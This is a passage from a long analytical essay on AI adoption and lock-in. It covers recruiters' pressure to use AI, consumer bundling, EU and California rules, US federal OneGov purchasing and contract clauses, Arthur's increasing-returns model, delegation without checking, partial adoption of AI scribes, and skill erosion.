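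The study had six interviewees in medicine and only two in law, which is enough to suggest explanations but not to show how common they are. Its account of medicine may also be out of date, since hospitals can now get AI that summarises a patient's record inside the record system. Interviewees said clinicians warmed to AI as they used it more, especially once their hospital offered an approved version. In that case, the employer's decision to offer AI changes the professional's decision about using it, even without an order.

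Yu and colleagues define adoption by a professional as *voluntary* and consistent use. This definition makes sense for a senior doctor or a judge, whose standing protects their judgement, but fits less well where a manager sets targets for using AI.

### Recruiters under pressure

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals between September and December 2025 for *Resume-ing Control*. Many first said they had chosen generative AI to work faster, but as they went on, the choice looked less free.

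Some of the pressure came from colleagues, who seemed to be filling jobs more quickly with AI, and some came from the employer. One recruiter said that the following year's corporate goals would include using AI to be more productive, and that a manager had told each member of staff to look for ways to use it more. Under such a goal, employees can decide where to use AI but not whether to use it. Another recruiter said, "The company is asking us to use it". Some countries require employers to consult staff before introducing such systems, but these recruiters worked in the United States and described decisions made by their superiors.

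Job applicants were the third source of pressure. Recruiters said that AI had made applying so easy that they were receiving many irrelevant applications, including one from a salesperson for a content editor job. They used AI filters to cope. Applicants also used AI to match their CVs to the job description, which made recruiters suspicious of any candidate who looked perfect. Several recruiters fell back on gut instinct. No manager ordered any of this, and a recruiter who gave up AI would still have had to deal with applicants who used it.

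The recruiters in the sample included a chief executive, a chief operating officer and several directors of recruitment, so they were not all workers whose bosses had forced AI on them. Some of the strongest statements that AI was necessary came from these senior people. One director said that a company not using AI was "gonna die". Even people who set the goals for others evidently felt that they had little choice, because they feared falling behind competitors.

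A larger limitation is that Surati and colleagues recruited only people who already used generative AI in hiring, so the study can't show how many recruiters refused or what happened to them. It is good evidence that people can feel pushed into using AI and still call it a choice, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

Recruiters also had less control after adoption than they thought. Nearly all said that they made the hiring decisions, but many used AI to write the job description, the interview questions and the scoring guide, and to summarise the interviews. One passed AI summaries on to the hiring manager and said that people rarely checked them against the transcript. Another, whose AI agent approved about 15% of applicants, said she could move those applicants to an interview "almost blindly", and still felt in control because she had given the agent its instructions. She did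 have some control, since she could change the instructions, but she would have little reason to do so unless she looked at some of the applicants the agent had turned down.

The McKinsey survey suggests that AI at work has negative effects more often for people in less senior jobs. Among midlevel managers and staff without management duties, 47% reported at least one negative effect from a list that included stress, mental fatigue and pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. Most people at every level still said that AI had made them more productive, so many might have chosen to use it anyway.

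### Consumers and defaults

Consumers don't have employers setting targets for their AI use, but companies often add AI to products they already use. Google began putting AI-written summaries above many of its search results in 2024. Someone who searches the same way they did five years ago may now read an AI's answer several times a day without having decided to use AI.

This makes consumer adoption difficult to count. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026), 57% of American adults said in June 2025 that they or someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. The most common use was searching for information, at 35%. People who had only seen an AI summary above their search results might have answered yes or no. Only 14% trusted the information AI gave them, so much of this use probably reflects convenience more than trust.

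With bundling, the consumer also pays for the AI. Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its home subscriptions for Word, Excel and other programs, and raised the price. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued the company, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million customers. According to the commission, Microsoft told subscribers that they could accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, and did not mention a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, which customers could find only by starting to cancel. Microsoft apologised the next month and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to the Classic plan.

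Any one subscriber could easily leave Copilot, save money, keep their documents and carry on using Word as before. If the commission is right, many kept paying because they did not know they could refuse. A regulator can fix that with a clear notice, which is much easier than helping a clinic stop using an AI scribe after it has rebuilt its appointments around one.

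## How do governments decide, as regulators and as buyers?

Governments often stop firms from using an AI system in a particular way, but they rarely make a firm adopt one. A regulator can ban a use, require approval before a product goes on sale, place duties on the organisations that use it, or restrict a system that is already on the market. Firms still make some decisions themselves under each of these measures. Governments also buy AI for their own staff, and a buyer as large as the US federal government can change a product by refusing to buy it on the seller's terms.

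### Bans on particular uses

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in every member state, has banned a short list of practices since February 2025. They include building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Most of the bans cover a particular use of a technology, which can still be sold for other uses. Employers may not use AI to infer their employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre could still buy software that detects anger in a voice and use it on callers, but not on the staff who answer them. California will have a similar rule from January 2027, also with a safety exception, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California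 Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

Some bans apply only to decisions based on AI alone. European police may not use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. They may use it to support a human assessment of whether a person took part in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts.

California took this approach to firing in its No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. Employers may not use a result the reviewer cannot corroborate, and they must tell the employee about the system's part in the decision. The National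 Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to.

ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) notes that the Act does not ban the systems. A firm still decides whether to buy software that scores its staff, what the software measures and how long a reviewer spends on each case. The reviewer may use the same data as the system, so a hurried manager could easily repeat its conclusion. The law does not cover hiring, so the recruiter who moved her AI agent's chosen applicants to interview almost without looking could do the same in California without breaking it. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have covered hiring and promotion and would usually have required employers to give notice before using such a system.

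### Approval before sale

Medicine has some of the strictest rules. A company that wants to sell AI for diagnosing disease generally needs permission first. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. Most went through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows, usually without a new clinical trial, that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. In the EU, most such software needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to assess products.

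Regulators approve a product before hospitals have organised their work around it, which is when Collingridge thought control was still easy. There is also an economic case for delaying adoption when mistakes are hard to undo. But the regulator assesses a particular version of the software, which changes over time. The FDA therefore lets a maker submit a plan of future changes with its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without seeking approval again.

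Hospitals still choose whether to buy an approved device, and doctors decide whether to follow its advice. American law also generally lets doctors use a device for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed. A maker can sometimes avoid the FDA approval process by leaving out the feature that requires it. For example, the maker of an AI scribe can design it not to suggest diagnoses.

These rules cover the sale of AI systems, and California has added one that covers their use. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. A hospital could buy an approved diagnostic system and still break this rule if it let the system decide alone.

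### Duties on the organisation that uses AI

The AI Act treats some uses as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan or qualifies for public benefits, and permits them under conditions. Some conditions apply to the company that develops the system (the "provider" in the Act) and others to the organisation that uses it (the "deployer").

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight of the system to someone with the training and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Public bodies and some private firms, such as banks that assess borrowers, must also examine how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it.

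Under the Act, a deployer that has reason to think a system is dangerous must suspend its use and tell the provider. Kim and colleagues found that in American health systems nobody was clearly responsible for noticing when a model should be retired. The Act would require someone to monitor the model.

An amendment that took effect in July postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities, however, will eventually have to comply for older systems too. The postponement therefore gives private firms more time to adopt systems that may never have to meet the new standards.

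Even when the duties apply, the employer will decide whether to use AI to screen applicants. The Act gives workers a right to know about the system, but any right to refuse it comes from national labour law or a collective agreement.

### Restricting a model already on sale

Many firms build their products on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do a wide range of tasks. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents from a laboratory and evaluate a model itself. It can also ask the laboratory to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the laboratory's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

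Before asking for any of this, the Commission can open talks with the laboratory, which may then offer its own commitments. The laboratory would therefore often choose how to fix a fault. The firms that use the model would have little say. If the Commission had a model withdrawn, they could choose a replacement, but they could keep the original only if it had open weights and they were running their own copy.

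The Commission can learn from actual use before it acts, which is an advantage over approval before sale. But by then thousands of firms may have built products on a model, and withdrawing it could harm them, so the Commission might reasonably settle for a weaker remedy. The power to withdraw a model is probably easiest to use in the weeks after its release.

### ChatGPT for a dollar

Governments have been less cautious as buyers. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the US government, offered federal agencies a year of OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude for $1 per agency. Google's Gemini cost 47 cents. The deals were part of a programme called OneGov. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products through the programme, making them available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov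 AI deals are ending* (2026).

That number measures access, not use. In a 2026 commentary for Federal News Network, the procurement lawyer Michael Garland notes that it is somewhat larger than the estimated federal workforce, so it may count some people more than once. OpenAI claims over a million users, but its figure includes users in state and local governments.

The first argument for the deals is that governments buy things slowly. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said that agencies wanted to try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition", according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. For a dollar, an agency could find out whether its staff had any use for a chatbot. It could also compare three chatbots, which is harder when each requires an expensive contract.

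A single buyer can also bargain better than dozens of separate ones. Agencies have often paid different prices for identical software. FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* reports that Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare, called using OneGov for cloud services a "no-brainer" for this reason. Some agencies have used the OneGov offers to negotiate their own contracts, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

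GSA claims that the AI deals saved $1.4 billion, which is $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees it now says the deals cover. The saving is real only if agencies would otherwise have bought the same products at the normal price, and many would surely have bought fewer.

### The protest over lock-in

Ask Sage, a small company that sells its own generative AI products to agencies, protested the ChatGPT and Claude deals within days. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force and the Space Force, argued that the deals were "100% designed to get people locked in". The company then filed a third protest, against the Gemini deal. It also complained that the products didn't meet federal security requirements and that the deals got around competition rules, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

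Ask Sage, a competitor, could hardly match a price of $1, so it had its own reasons to object. But part of the argument doesn't depend on its motives. Garland explains that the deals covered the chat interface and generally left out the API. An agency needs API access to build software that can send each request to whichever company's model suits it best. However, the missing API may also have limited lock-in, because without it, an agency would have struggled to build much of its own software around ChatGPT.

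The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts, did not consider whether the deals created lock-in. Its decision on ChatGPT, GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), depended on how GSA had made the deal. GSA had added ChatGPT in June 2024 to an existing contract with Carahsoft, which resells software to the government, and changed that contract's price list in August 2025. GAO reviews the award of contracts and generally leaves later changes to the agencies that manage the contracts.

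GAO can review a contract change that goes beyond the scope of the original contract, and Ask Sage protested on that ground. Only a company that bid for the contract, or might have, can bring such a protest. GAO dismissed Ask Sage's protest in December 2025 because the company sold its products through Carahsoft and was therefore a supplier. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) calls these protests the only serious challenges to OneGov.

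The dismissal shows how little outside review such a decision may receive, though it is weak evidence about the merits of the deals. GSA made a chatbot available to millions of people by amending a price list. Each agency still had to place an order, but at $1 for the year, it had little reason to investigate what would happen afterward.

### When the cheap year ended

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, expected agencies to face the real costs when the deals came up for renewal. She doubted that the technology itself locked agencies into one product. But she worried that staff would get used to a tool and find it a nuisance to move their work, which would weaken the government's bargaining power.

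The new deals give her argument mixed support. OpenAI's deal runs until the end of 2028 and charges by the amount of text the models process, at half the normal price and with no minimum spending, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic offers a 40% discount on similar terms, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. GSA signed this deal while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Google has extended its 47-cent offer twice, most recently to February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

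An agency can therefore stop paying OpenAI or Anthropic at any time, and it can use both. This lock-in is weaker than Ask Sage feared. But agencies that paid $1 for a year now pay for every request, and the analyst firm Gartner warns that such bills are hard to predict. The discounts are also poor evidence of bargaining power, because the suppliers set the original prices.

The freedom to change supplier does not reduce an agency's reliance on AI. If an agency withdrew all its chatbots, staff could keep using AI privately. A Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop found that 27% of government professionals had used AI tools their organisation hadn't approved.

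### What the budget office requires

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had already warned agencies about supplier lock-in. On 3 April 2025 it issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) mainly urges agencies to adopt AI faster. On lock-in, it says only that agencies "should consider" contract terms that prevent it and should favour products that work with other companies' systems. It is stricter about AI that seriously affects people's rights or safety. An agency must have a plan to stop using such a system if it performs badly, and must stop if it cannot adequately reduce the risks.

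M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), goes further. When an agency invites bids, it should generally ask for proposals that make it easier to change supplier. When it signs a contract, it *must* include terms on lock-in, where applicable. OMB leaves the choice of terms open, but its examples are fairly specific:

- The supplier passes on the knowledge needed to run the system.
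- The agency can move its data and models elsewhere.
- The agency gets rights to code and models produced under the contract.
- The supplier is open about its licensing and prices.

Agencies should decide in advance, where feasible, what would make them stop using a system. Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the supplier on how it will retrieve its data and in what format.

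The memorandum has large gaps. It exempts the intelligence agencies, AI in national security systems, and common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. An agency can therefore acquire AI in an ordinary software update without these protections. The memorandum also applied only to contracts for which agencies invited bids from about the end of September 2025, 180 days after its publication, and to renewals after that date. GSA made the $1 deals in August by changing an older contract, so the rules on lock-in seem not to have covered them at the start.

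A harder problem, Garland argues, is that an agency may own its data and still be unable to use it elsewhere. Documents and chats move easily, but a model fine-tuned on one company's platform will not run on another's, and agents set up with one company's tools often won't either. A contract cannot fix this without a common standard, and nobody has written one. The problem matters a lot for an agency that has built its own agents, but much less for one whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails.

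### Contract terms as regulation

Governments can also use their contracts to regulate AI companies. A company that refuses the terms loses the sale, so a large buyer can get changes that no legislature has voted on. GSA did this with a standard clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers contracts involving large language models. Suppliers may not train their models on government data without permission. They must give the government ways to oversee what a model does and a record of the steps it takes, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. They must also report within seven days any change that makes a model materially less safe or accurate, and the government can suspend a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

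The clause affects companies that have no contract with the government. A contractor that builds a product on another company's model must pass some of the terms on to any subcontractor that handles government data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says the contractor may also depend on the model's developer to report changes and security incidents, and advises contractors to rewrite their supply agreements. Other customers might benefit if the developer offers everyone the same notices, but it could equally build a separate version for the government.

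Sellers had considerable influence over these terms. The first draft, in March 2026, banned AI components from foreign companies and required suppliers to let the government move its data freely to competitors. It also forbade suppliers to refuse certain work because of their own policies, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). After industry objected, GSA replaced the foreign ban with a preference for American systems. It also dropped a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose", as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes. That licence would have let the government decide how the AI could be used, which laboratories normally decide in their terms of use. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic was over the same issue.

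The final version of the GSA's rule on buying large language models applies only where a language model is a material feature of the product, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). It still covers moving data and planning for the end of a contract.

Regulating through contracts is quick, but it has fewer checks than legislation. GSA put the clause into effect as a "deviation" from its purchasing rules and left the formal rulemaking for later, although it took public comments on the drafts. The clause also lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use this phrase to exclude companies whose models produce content they dislike, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. That would give officials some influence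 over how laboratories train their models.

### Do public buyers have the expertise?

Good terms are of little use if the buyer doesn't know which ones to ask for or how to check them. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah for the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). In those contracts, 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Some contracts ran for a decade or more.

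These are percentages of provisions, not contracts, so they don't show that nearly all the contracts ignored fairness. One well-written provision might be enough. But Kim and Kesari also argue that agencies might not ask whether a supplier has tested its system for bias, because the usual process looks at cost, the supplier's qualifications and compliance with existing rules. They believe many agencies lack the staff to judge how well an AI system performs or to negotiate its price.

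Governments can also lack bargaining power. An opinion article in the Observer, by an employee of a research consultancy that advises organisations on AI, argues that a few dominant AI companies can set their terms and change them without negotiating. The article is mainly about private firms, but a small town is surely in no better position. The federal government can insist on more, as GSA's clause shows, though even GSA gave up several of its demands.

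OMB wants agencies to bring together lawyers, engineers, privacy specialists and purchasing staff for each acquisition. It also says they should test a system on data that the supplier hasn't seen and that resembles the data it will process in use. A large department can probably manage this. For smaller governments, Kim and Kesari recommend standard contract clauses, closer review of riskier systems and a fact sheet from every supplier. These measures would let a purchasing officer do a decent job without being an expert on AI.

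Governments can also share expertise by buying together. One state negotiates a contract, and other states and towns use it without repeating the work. A county with no AI specialist could then get the terms a much larger state negotiated. But if that state overlooked how hard the contract would be to leave, every government that joined would face the same difficulty.

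## How can early choices make later ones hard to change?

A badly written contract can trap a customer with one supplier, but customers can also get stuck because of what earlier customers chose. The standard account of how this happens is Arthur's (1989) *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Arthur found that chance events can lead such a market to settle on one technology, not necessarily the better one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may then do little to change the result.

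### Arthur's model

Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, explains the model with an example. Half of all adopters value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half value them the other way round. Each existing adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for the next person. The first few people choose the one they prefer. But if A has 40 adopters and B has 10, someone who prefers B gets 8 + 4 = 12 from A and only 10 + 1 = 11 from B, so they choose A.

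A lead of 20 adopters adds 2 points to A's relative value, which cancels the difference in taste. Once A leads by more than 20, every new adopter chooses A, so its lead keeps growing and B never gets another adopter. The same happens in reverse if B gets far enough ahead.

Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, depending on who happens to come next. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical appendix, treats the lead as a random walk between two barriers, one at which each technology wins. The walk is certain to reach one of them eventually, so one technology must win. If people who find the two equally good stick with their original preference, the contest ends when one technology leads by 21, which takes 441 adopters on average (21 squared).

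In the model, chance decides which of two technologies wins. Both are equally likely to win at the start, but an early lead of only seven adopters raises one technology's probability of winning to two in three. Nobody makes a mistake, since each person picks the technology that is worth most to them at the time.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the model, contrasts this with technologies that become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once builders have used the best dam sites. Such technologies end up sharing the market, and the order in which buyers arrive makes no lasting difference.

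The earlier paper also explains why subsidies stop working. When neither technology is far ahead, a small payment can tip the balance. But if A leads by 60, getting someone to choose B takes a payment of more than 4 points if they prefer B, and more than 8 if they prefer A. Both sums grow with every new adopter of A.

In this version of the model, neither technology is better for everyone, so it hardly matters which one wins, but Arthur also considered a case where it does matter. Everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 4. Each person who adopts A raises its value by 0.1, and each person who adopts B raises its value by 0.3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next person, whereas B would have been worth 31 if the same 90 people had chosen it.

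These results depend on strong assumptions. Arthur's adopters have to choose when their old equipment wears out, so they can't wait to see which technology does better, and they keep what they choose. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers. These assumptions fit the early choice of a railway gauge fairly well, but they fit an AI subscription poorly, because a company sells it and the customer can cancel it.

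The benefit of having more users must also keep growing. If it levels off, Arthur noted, both technologies can survive. In the first example, if earlier adopters could never add more than 2 points to a technology's value, nobody would give up the one they preferred.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The theory's most famous example comes from the economic historian Paul David in 1985. The designers of an early typewriter chose the QWERTY layout partly to stop the machine from jamming. That machine soon went out of use, but typing schools and manuals happened to teach touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people who knew the layout, and people learned the layout because offices had the machines. August Dvorak's rival keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, gained only a small following. David repeated a claim that typists who switched to it would recover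 the cost of retraining within ten days of starting.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the experiments behind such claims were dubious. They cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most, and argued that retraining typists would never recover its cost. According to Puffert, the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts the advantage at about 10%.

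Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis were right that switching from QWERTY would cost more than it gained. But he points out that they never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY won. They suggested that manufacturers could have taught typing on rival keyboards, but didn't show that any did. QWERTY may well have won by luck and still not be worth replacing.

### When is lock-in a mistake?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that economists use "path dependence" for three kinds of situation. Sometimes an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when two technologies are equally good and one happens to win. Sometimes people come to regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. And sometimes people know, or could have known, that another option is better and have a feasible way to get it, but stay where they are. Liebowitz and Margolis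 count only this last case as a market failure, and they doubt that it happens often.

Their main reason is that someone could make money by preventing it. If B will be better once enough people use it, B's owner can sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. Companies do think this way. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, formerly of the computer company Sun Microsystems, as saying that Sun based its launch of the programming language Java on Arthur's ideas.

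The $1 chatbots that American agencies bought in 2025 look like the same tactic. Liebowitz and Margolis would see such a price as a way for a good product to overcome a rival's head start, while Ask Sage saw it as a trap. The price could be either, because a rich company can also use low prices to protect a product no better than its competitors'. Liebowitz and Margolis would answer that the owner of the better product can afford to spend more, since it has more to gain. But that argument holds only if investors can tell early which product will be better, and with AI they often can't.

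Puffert objects more broadly that most of the interesting cases involve people who could not foresee what would happen. Liebowitz and Margolis do not call a result inefficient if nobody could have known better, but people still have to live with it.

His strongest example is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. One historian has defended the wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but another, Scott, found that few customers benefited from such deliveries, and that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. However, collieries and others owned many of the wagons, and regulations protected their rights. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

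Whether the railways' delay was an avoidable mistake depends on what it would have cost to change the ownership rules earlier, which Scott did not estimate. Either way, replacing the wagons required many separate owners to act together, and that is the important fact for anyone who wants to prevent a repeat.

### Which sources of lock-in apply to AI?

Lock-in has four main sources. Network effects make a product more useful as more people use it. Learning improves a product with experience or makes its users more skilled. Complementary investment is money and effort spent on things that work with the product, such as typing lessons for the QWERTY keyboard. The fourth source is switching costs, which often include the cost of replacing those investments.

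Network effects in AI seem fairly weak. Someone who uses a chatbot to rewrite letters gains little when a stranger starts using the same one. The effect is stronger inside a firm whose staff share files and instructions in one supplier's product, and stronger still among users of a medical record system like Epic's. Suppliers also benefit from learning about mistakes their customers report, though a competitor can learn from its own customers.

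Most of what could keep a customer with an AI supplier falls under complementary investment and switching costs:

- **Prompts and workflows.** A firm may spend months adjusting its instructions to one model's habits. A different model may follow the same instructions differently, so the firm has to test them again.
- **Stored history.** A chatbot that has saved a user's preferences and past conversations can be more useful than a new one. Users can carry over some of this by pasting a summary into the new chatbot, but they may not remember everything it should include.
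- **Security certification.** A hospital or government agency may need to review a new supplier's security before using its product, which favours suppliers it has already approved.
- **Retraining.** Staff have to learn a new tool. If the firm has fine-tuned a model, it may also have to repeat that work.

The need to retest prompts is a weaker reason to stay with a supplier than it looks, because customers who stay must also retest whenever the supplier retires a model. Switching is discouraged only by the extra work of moving to a competitor's model instead of the supplier's own replacement. Certification can be a stronger reason to stay, since a hospital that keeps its supplier may not need a new security review. An agency that approves two suppliers at the outset avoids much of that problem.

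Stored history is different because it grows with use. A person who has used the same chatbot for three years has more to lose by switching than one who started last month. Stored history could become the main source of supplier lock-in for consumers, and perhaps for firms whose AI agents keep records of how the firm works.

None of these four costs depends much on what other customers do. A firm that wants a different AI model can usually pay the cost of moving and then use the new model normally, even if every other firm stays with the old one. By contrast, a typist who learned Dvorak in 1940 would have struggled to find an office with the right machine, however much they spent on lessons. AI suppliers could therefore have many customers who find it expensive to leave, even if no single supplier comes to dominate the market as one does in Arthur's model.

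### Similar interfaces and rapid turnover

Chatbots closely resemble each other. The user types a request in ordinary language and reads the answer, so someone who can use one can use another within minutes. Most models also work alike for programmers, who send text and get text back, and a tool like Cursor can offer models from several laboratories. Models still differ in how they handle files, call other software and follow instructions, and these differences matter more for agents than for chatbots.

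Arthur's model predicts slow lock-in if each additional user adds little to an AI product's value. Suppose each adopter in the first example added 0.01 instead of 0.1. A technology would then need a lead of more than 200 adopters before all later adopters chose it, and reaching that lead would take about 40,000 adopters on average instead of 441. One of the technologies might well change beyond recognition in that time.

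AI models do change quickly. They have rarely stayed long at the top of the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. Arthur's example suggests why this could prevent lock-in. If A leads by 30, everyone chooses it. But if B's owner releases a version worth 3 points more to everyone, people who prefer B will choose it again, and the two will compete again. A lead of 100 would survive the same improvement, so rapid progress protects competition best while no supplier is far ahead.

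Turnover on the index is only indirect evidence of whether customers switch providers. A laboratory can replace its own model at the top, and its customers then get the best model without switching. Many customers also don't need the best model. A clinic that wants a decent draft of a letter has little reason to switch every time the ranking changes.

### Delegation without checking

People can also get stuck in a *way* of using AI. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's equation to people who hand work to AI and accept the result with little or no checking. The value of doing so is:

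U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

Here n is the number of people who delegate in this way, P is the quality of the result and C is the effort it takes. The last term, rn, is the advantage of doing what others do, which grows as more people delegate. In Arthur's model the first term is a fixed preference, such as the 10 or 8 in the example above. Hila lets it fall once delegation is widespread, because unnoticed errors accumulate and people get worse at judging the results.

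The pressure to delegate can therefore increase while the quality of the work declines. Hila compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they all checked their work, but each person does better by not checking. Someone who checks carefully takes longer and falls behind once most colleagues have stopped checking.

This conclusion comes partly from the form of the equation, which divides quality by effort. Suppose a careful worker produces a report of quality 8 in four hours, and a colleague who delegates produces one of quality 4 in one hour. The careful report scores 2 and the delegated one scores 4, so delegation scores twice as high even though the report is half as good. That might be reasonable for routine emails, but it is a bad way to value a medication list, where one error can cancel out all the time saved.

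Hila doesn't claim this outcome is inevitable. If quality falls fast enough, the first term shrinks by more than the last one grows, and people have a reason to start checking again. A lasting minority of careful users could also keep standards up, and employers could require staff to show where their information came from. The paper contains no data, so it explains how such a trap could form but doesn't show that one exists. If one did form, switching to another chatbot would not help, because the problem would be the habit of not checking.

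### Stuck in partial adoption

Lock-in can also hold adoption back. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) uses AI scribes to explain why doctors might take up a tool quickly while their clinic hardly changes. In its model, a doctor can ignore the scribe, use it only to save time on notes (partial adoption), or reorganise their appointments around it (genuine adoption). Reorganising is worthwhile only if enough colleagues do it too, because one doctor can't change the booking system or the way administrative staff work.

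Doctors can get stuck at partial adoption, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose partial adoption gives a doctor 3 points of benefit and takes away 1, for a net gain of 2. Genuine adoption gives 2 points directly but takes away 4 through disruption, so a doctor who tries it alone loses 2. If enough colleagues join in, each doctor also gets 6 points from a clinic that runs better, for a net gain of 4. Every doctor would prefer that result, but none wants to switch first, because the first to switch is worse off until enough others follow.

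The model has two stable outcomes. Either all the doctors reorganise, or they all use the scribe just for notes. Not using the scribe is unstable because any doctor can gain by using it for notes. A survey that counted users would show full adoption in both stable outcomes.

Distrust makes the problem worse. A hospital may promise doctors a share of the time they save, then fill that time with extra patients. Doctors who expect this have no reason to reorganise their work, so the hospital never gets the chance to prove them wrong. Disapproval from colleagues can also discourage doctors from working differently. Ercole argues that these difficulties are greatest for the technologies that could improve a health system most, because those require the most people to change together.

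Nobody has fitted this model to data. It could explain why scribe users in the five-hospital study saw so few extra patients, but a simpler explanation is that they may not have saved enough time each day for another appointment, even in a perfectly organised clinic. The model also assumes that it would be worth the disruption for everyone to reorganise, but patients who like longer appointments might disagree.

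Ercole recommends that whole teams adopt a tool together, after the hospital has put the doctors' share of the gains in a contract. In the model, even a failed attempt can make the next one easier. Once enough doctors have reorganised, the cost of working in the new way starts to fall, and it stays lower if they later go back, because people have begun to forget the old routines. But a clinic that has forgotten how it worked before the scribe would also find it harder to give the scribe up.

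## Can loss of skill make reliance on AI hard to reverse?

Someone who hands a task to AI gets less practice at it. If their skill fades, working alone becomes less attractive than it was before they adopted AI. This effect is close to zero on the first day and grows with use, and switching to another company's AI does not reduce it.

Two mathematical models from autumn 2026 describe what could follow if many people lost skill in this way. Some of the most direct evidence on whether people do lose it comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

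### Lambiotte's model

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, imagines a population in which everyone does the same task, either alone or with AI. Work done alone is worth the person's skill, s, which ranges from 0 to 1, so expert work is worth 1. AI-assisted work is worth b, whoever does it. Skill then changes at these rates:

- Working alone: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)
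- Using AI: ds/dt = −λs

Skill rises toward its full level with practice and decays with reliance on AI. In the main example, the decay rate λ is 0.2, so if time is measured in weeks, an expert who switches to AI keeps 82% of their skill after one week and 37% after five.

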